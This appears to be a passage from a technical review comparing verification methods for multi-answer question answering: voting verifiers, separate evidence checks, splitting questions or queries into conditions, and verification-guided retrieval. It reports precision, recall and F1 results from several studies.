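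Three verdicts also don't cover sources that disagree, as when one passage lists a musician as a member of a school's staff and another denies it. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) tested four models on 150 claims with conflicting evidence. The prompt explained when to answer "conflicting", but the models picked a side for 21% to 48% of the claims. Xu points out that further searching can fix a lack of evidence but not a conflict, because the conflict isn't caused by missing evidence.

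### Asking several verifiers

If one model's verdict is unreliable, a system can ask several and count the votes. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) did this in *A²SEARCH* to prepare training data for a model that searches for answers. They started from about 50,000 questions, each with one official answer, and looked for other correct answers. Five search models produced 208,829 attempts whose answers differed from the official ones. Four other models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and o4-mini) then judged whether the text found in each attempt supported its answer, partly supported it or didn't support it.

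Only "supported" counted as a vote. For each threshold, two of the researchers read 100 of the accepted answers and judged whether they were valid.

| Votes required | Share of attempts kept | Valid according to the human check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.3% | 64% |
| 2 | 17.3% | 79% |
| 3 | 9.4% | 96% |
| 4 | 4.6% | 99% |

Multiplying the two percentages roughly estimates how many valid answers survive. Requiring three votes instead of one keeps about half of them, and requiring all four keeps about a quarter. Zhang and colleagues chose three, which is sensible for training data because wrong examples do harm and millions of attempts are available. Discarding half of the right answers would be much harder to justify in a list filter.

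The votes would be more useful for marking answers than for filtering them. Subtracting the rows of the table shows that about 47% of answers with one or two votes were valid, compared with 96% of those with three or four. A system could label answers with three or four votes as confirmed and those with one or two as unconfirmed, so readers would know that the unconfirmed ones are about as likely to be wrong as right.

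The four models disagreed mainly about borderline cases. Each labeled between 67% and 73% of the attempts unsupported, but o4-mini labeled 20.8% supported and 6.8% partly supported, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet labeled 8.5% supported and 21.4% partly supported. Under a rule that requires a unanimous vote, the strictest model largely determines the result. RI²VER avoids some of this ambiguity by checking conditions separately. An answer that meets one of two conditions is "partly supported" when a model judges the whole question, but gets one "True" and one "False" when the model judges each condition.

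Extra votes help less if the models make the same mistakes. In the experiment with 300 claims, Pavlíček and colleagues found that the larger Qwen model and Google's Gemma 4 31B were both wrong on 124 claims when they had the proper evidence, and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. Asking the smaller Qwen model five times, with the passages in a different order each time, raised the number of correct verdicts from 186 to 196, a gain of 3.3 percentage points for about five times the computation. RI²VER's verifier already takes up most of its running time, so doing the same there would make it much slower in order to recover a few answers.

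## Does a separate check still help when the first answer is better?

When the first list is good, a filter has fewer wrong items to remove but can still delete correct ones by mistake. Scales and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closest to testing how these effects balance, in an experiment with two 2024 models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash.

### A first prompt that demands evidence

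The experiment used 100 QUEST questions from LOFT, a set of tests for models that can read very long inputs. LOFT replaces QUEST's 325,505 Wikipedia pages with extracts from 328, which a model can read all at once.

To build the hand-checked answer key, Scales and colleagues pooled the old key with the answers their systems had proposed, then checked each item against the extracts, the full Wikipedia page and outside sources such as IMDB. They left debatable items out of the scores. "Swiss Films about stalking" had no definite answer, because one film in the old key was debatable and the other was wrong.

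The plain prompt contains five worked examples and an instruction to list the matching documents. With a more demanding prompt (the "evidence prompt" in the tables below), the model fills in a form for each candidate, with quotations for and against it, reasoning about each condition, and a final "TRUE" or "FALSE". The instructions are to gather candidates generously and then use the form to remove the wrong ones. The first answer from the evidence prompt therefore already includes a check, although the model makes all the judgments in one reply.

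In an optional separate check, the model then judges every candidate on the form again, one at a time, using the whole question and the documents cited for that candidate. The check includes candidates that the first prompt marked "FALSE", so it can restore right answers as well as delete wrong ones, whereas RI²VER's filter can only delete answers.

These are the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro when a retriever first picked the 40 most relevant entities:

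| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Evidence prompt | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Evidence prompt, then separate check | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Separate check on all 40 entities, with no first answer | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

The better first prompt raised F1 by 0.14, and the separate check added only 0.02. Most of that 0.02 came from restored answers, since recall rose by 0.03 and precision by 0.01.

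A check that could only delete answers might have made these lists worse. Scales and colleagues also tested the check alone on 371 candidates, which included the right answers in the new key and wrong ones that models had proposed. Its precision was 0.84, its recall 0.89 and its accuracy 0.83. These figures imply that it accepted 89% of about 226 right candidates and 26% of about 145 wrong ones. By the estimates given earlier, RI²VER's filter keeps 87% of the smaller Llama's right candidates and 22% of its wrong ones, so the two checks separate right answers from wrong ones about equally well.

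But the evidence prompt left only about 16 wrong items across all 100 questions. Putting these figures into the break-even rule gives

$$(0.89 - 0.26) \times 16 \approx 10 \quad\text{against}\quad (1 - 0.89) \times 226 \approx 25$$

Deletion would raise F1 only if the left side were larger. This calculation is rough because the check may make fewer mistakes on right answers that the first prompt has already accepted.

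A gain of 0.02 is also small for a test with 100 questions, and it did not appear in every version of the experiment. The next table gives F1 before and after the separate check. In the last column, the model wrote its reasoning in prose before filling in each form, for both the first answer and the check.

| Model and text supplied | Evidence prompt | Evidence prompt with prose reasoning |
|---|---|---|
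| Pro, 40 retrieved entities | 0.81 → 0.83 | 0.76 → 0.74 |
| Pro, whole collection | 0.74 → 0.76 | 0.74 → 0.72 |
| Flash, 40 retrieved entities | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.76 → 0.72 |
| Flash, whole collection | 0.54 → 0.53 | 0.60 → 0.57 |

The check helped in three of the eight comparisons and hurt in five. On average it lowered F1 by a little under 0.01. Prose reasoning seems to have made it stricter. For Pro with retrieved entities, precision rose from 0.90 to 0.95 but recall fell from 0.75 to 0.71. When tested alone, Flash's check accepted 93% of correct candidates without prose reasoning and 77% with it. This fits Song and colleagues' finding that step-by-step reasoning usually strengthens a model's tendency to answer "no".

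Scales and colleagues also wrote 28 simpler questions, without "and", "or" or "not". On these, the check lowered the F1 of Pro's evidence prompt from 0.75 to 0.74. Precision was already 0.94 before the check, but recall was only 0.66 because the simpler questions have longer answer lists and the model left many items out.

### Why RI²VER's filter gained more

On QAMPARI, RI²VER's filter raised F1 by 20 points for the smaller Llama and by 5 for the larger one, compared with 2 points here. The number of wrong candidates on the first list probably explains most of the difference, and is the only explanation that Scales and colleagues' results can isolate.

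The last row of the first table above shows the check applied to an unfiltered list of 40 retrieved entities. Only about two of the 40 are right for an average question, so accepting them all would give an F1 of roughly 0.1. Checking each one raised it to 0.77. The same model, with the same check and documents, therefore gained more than 0.6 on an unfiltered list and 0.02 on a good one. Most of the 38 wrong entities were probably easy to reject, which inflates the gain, but so were many of the smaller Llama's mistakes in RI²VER.

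Checking all 40 entities still had a lower F1 than the evidence prompt, and it took 40 calls to the model instead of one. Its recall was higher (0.91 compared with 0.79), so it could suit a search where missing a correct item is worse than including a wrong one.

The effect of model size is harder to assess. Flash gained no more than Pro from a check added to the evidence prompt. But Flash reached an F1 of 0.79 when it judged all 40 entities separately, with prose reasoning and an explanation of how QUEST's questions use "and" and "or". That was higher than with any first answer and almost equal to Pro's 0.80 under the same conditions. Separate judgments seem to help a weaker model that can't manage the whole task in one prompt. Flash also needed the prose reasoning. Without it or the extra explanation, its precision on the 40 entities was 0.47, compared with Pro's 0.74.

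Neither study varied the size of the text collection, so its effect remains unknown. The retriever found 99% of the right answers among 328 entities, whereas RI²VER's 200 passages, drawn from 25.9 million, contained 72.5%. A large collection could make a filter more useful by producing more wrong candidates, or less useful because evidence for right answers is more often missing.

Splitting the question can explain only a small part of the difference, since the smaller Llama kept nearly 16 of its 20 points when the question was not split. RI²VER's extra passage for each check also matters less than the candidate list, since removing the passage lowered scores by one to three points. Google DeepMind's check had no such passage and used only documents that the first answer had cited.

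Scales and colleagues did not run their check on the plain prompt's lists, which had more errors to remove, and Chen and colleagues did not try a reader that has to justify each answer. If such a reader proposed far fewer wrong names, RI²VER's filter might help much less than it did.

### Does splitting still help newer models?

Both studies used older models, so splitting might have compensated for weaknesses that newer models no longer have. Zhang and colleagues at Duke University tested splitting with three models from 2026 or shortly before, on a different kind of task. Their system, DecoVal, helps a model decide whether a database query written by another model answers the user's question.

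One example in the DecoVal paper asks for the average yearly revenue from small orders of certain parts, where "small" means less than 20% of the average order for that part. DecoVal divides the query into four pieces, which find the parts, calculate the threshold for each part, select the orders below it, and add up the revenue. If the query mistakenly used an average over all parts, it could look reasonable when read as a whole. The mistake is easier to see in the threshold piece, because the threshold should depend on the particular part but doesn't.

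A program splits the query and guarantees that the pieces recombine into the original. A model then writes a short requirement for each piece, and the checking model judges whether the piece meets it. DecoVal accepts the query only if every piece passes, the same rule that RI²VER applies to its checks.

The test had 305 queries, 62 correct and 243 wrong. Splitting a query also gives the model more chances to reject it, so Zhang and colleagues included a control in which the model judged the whole query as many times as there were pieces and rejected it if any judgment was negative. The results below are for GPT-5.6 Sol.

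| Check | Wrong queries rejected | Correct queries rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Whole query, once | 61 (25.1%) | 6 |
| Whole query, repeated | 83 (34.2%) | 6 |
| Split into pieces | 97 (39.9%) | 8 |

Splitting caught 36 more errors than a single judgment, but repeating that judgment without splitting it caught 22 of those, so the remaining 14 are the better measure of what splitting adds. Chen and colleagues had no comparable control, so some of the benefit they found from splitting may also come from having more chances to reject a candidate.

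Splitting queries into pieces raised the share of errors caught by 7.0 to 16.9 percentage points across the three models. Finer splitting caught more errors but also rejected more correct queries. With about eight pieces per query instead of one, the share of errors caught rose by 27 to 35 points, and the share of correct queries accepted fell by 29 to 35 points. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the average of these two shares changed by less than three points however finely DecoVal split the queries. GPT-5.6 Sol did clearly best with about four pieces, where its average was 5.8 points higher than with whole queries.

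Splitting also hid some errors. The whole-query check caught 13 errors that DecoVal missed. In one, a join kept unmatched rows and a later step turned each of them into an extra result, but each piece looked right on its own. Splitting a composition question carries a similar risk.

The median cost of checking a query was $0.08 with DecoVal and $0.02 without splitting the check into pieces. About $0.01 of the difference came from preparing the pieces, which several checking models could share, and the rest came mainly from the additional judgments.

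The trade-off between catching errors and rejecting correct items should also apply to lists of answers, because it follows from requiring every check to pass, but the size of DecoVal's gain probably won't carry over. These queries averaged 209 tokens and about three database tables, while most list questions have one or two conditions. DecoVal's advantage was 10 to 13 points in the simpler half of the queries and 17 to 20 in the more complex half. The model also had the complete query, so the test didn't cover missing evidence, which causes most of RI²VER's wrong rejections.

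In *FineVerify*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested splitting on a task closer to RI²VER's. A search agent answers a question four times. The same model then splits the question into conditions, searches for evidence on each, and labels each one supported, not found or contradicted. The system returns the answer with the largest share of supported conditions. The comparison method also searches for evidence but gives each answer one overall confidence score.

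Across four collections, splitting raised accuracy from 64.7% to 67.4% for GPT-5-mini and from 75.2% to 76.9% for Gemini 3 Flash. On 200 questions from *DeepSearchQA*, GPT-5-mini gained 2.5 points (five questions) and Gemini gained 0.5 points (one question). Splitting therefore seems to help these newer models a little. Zhao and colleagues also tried treating "not found" as "supported", which lowered *DeepSearchQA* accuracy by 3.5 points for GPT-5-mini and 4.5 points for Gemini.

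Both models wrote good checks. The researchers reviewed 30 split questions from each and found one minor fault in total. They also looked at five wrong answers from each model. GPT-5-mini marked 43% of the conditions as met for its own wrong answers, while Gemini, the more accurate model, marked 81% as met for its own. Ten answers are too few to establish a pattern, but the difference fits the earlier suggestion that models that read better make more plausible mistakes.

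*Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (2026) reports that a checking agent tended to solve the whole task again when it had no list of specific points to check. It could then make the same reasoning errors as the agent it was checking.

### Using verified passages to find more answers

As first answers become more precise, omissions make up more of the remaining error, and a filter can't fix those. Qian and colleagues use verification to improve the search instead. Their system, Retrieve-Verify-Retrieve, works in two rounds:

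1. A retriever finds 100 passages for the question.
2. The Qwen verifier described earlier judges whether each passage is relevant.
3. The system adds the top few accepted passages to the question, and searches again with this longer query.
4. It returns the accepted passages from the first round and fills the remaining places, up to 100, from the second.

An ordinary retriever would return more passages like the ones added to the query. Qian and colleagues therefore trained the second-round retriever on queries that already include some useful passages, with a different useful passage as the target.

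They compared the system with two search agents on QAMPARI. All the methods in this table used retrievers trained on QAMPARI questions and built on the same base model, the strongest of the three they tried.

| Method | Answers contained in the 100 passages | Questions with every answer covered |
|---|---|---|
| One search | 66.0% | 29.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 58.1% | 21.3% |
| Search-R1 | 61.0% | 27.0% |
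| Retrieve-Verify-Retrieve | 68.7% | 33.7% |

(For questions with more than 100 answers, covering 100 counts as covering them all.)

Both agents did worse than a single search. Their developers had trained them mainly to find one answer through a chain of different searches, so the comparison doesn't show that agents in general are bad at finding complete sets. Retrieve-Verify-Retrieve took about 8.5 seconds per question, compared with 42 for Search-R1. It was not trained on QUEST, but the passages it retrieved there contained 30.5% of the answers, compared with 26.6% for a single search and about 22–23% for the agents.

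With Qwen as the verifier, the system covered every answer for 33.7% of QAMPARI questions. When it used the highest-ranked passages from each round without checking them, it did so for only 28.5%, slightly fewer than one search did. A perfect verifier, which accepted a passage exactly when it contained an answer from the key, raised this to 36.3%. Qwen therefore achieved about two thirds of the gain from a perfect verifier, and the proportion was similar with the other two retrievers.

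That is a good result for a verifier when only about a third of the passages it accepted were useful. Mistaken acceptances do less harm here than in a list filter, because an irrelevant passage only takes up one of 100 places or slightly misdirects the second search, while a wrongly accepted name becomes part of the answer.

The gap widened when Qian and colleagues ran more rounds. Gains stopped after the second round with Qwen but continued through all five with a perfect verifier. Accuracy may not be the only reason, because the perfect verifier in this test also chose passages containing different answers for the next query, while Qwen judged each passage by itself and could fill the query with several passages about the same answer. Even with the best retrievers, the second round added only 0.7 new answers per question to the 7.5 found in the first.

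### Search agents and complete lists

Tests of search agents on long lists also show many omissions. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 200 tasks that each required filling in a table from the web. One task was to list every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025 with its date, city and venue, which takes 533 rows. An agent succeeded only if the whole table was right.

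The best system, a team of agents running OpenAI's o3, succeeded 5.1% of the time on average. People working alone succeeded 20% of the time on a sample of the tasks. Agents got many individual cells right, with an F1 of up to 62.2%, but their recall was well below their precision on every part of the test. The systems are now more than a year old, and Wong and colleagues deliberately used simple agents and did not require them to review their own work.

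The scores in *DeepSearchQA* roughly indicate how much a filter could help stronger agents. Google's Gemini Deep Research agent returned exactly the right set for 66.1% of the prompts. For another 10.3%, it found every right answer but added at least one wrong one. A perfect filter would correct those and raise the success rate to about 76%, but it couldn't fix the remaining prompts, where the agent missed some or all of the right answers. GPT-5 Pro had similar results, with 65.2% exactly right and 8.1% complete but with wrong answers added.

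Neither of these two studies, nor *FineVerify*, measured the effect of checking each item on an agent's list separately.

*PANINI-DR* (2026) reports a related test, in which a research agent's intermediate findings were checked before the agent could build on them. On 200 questions from MoNaCo, a collection whose questions draw on many documents, the check raised the score from 0.517 to 0.583. It also increased the median amount of text the model processed per question about sixfold, from 47,000 to 288,000 tokens. Some of the improvement may come from the extra research the agent did after a finding failed the check.
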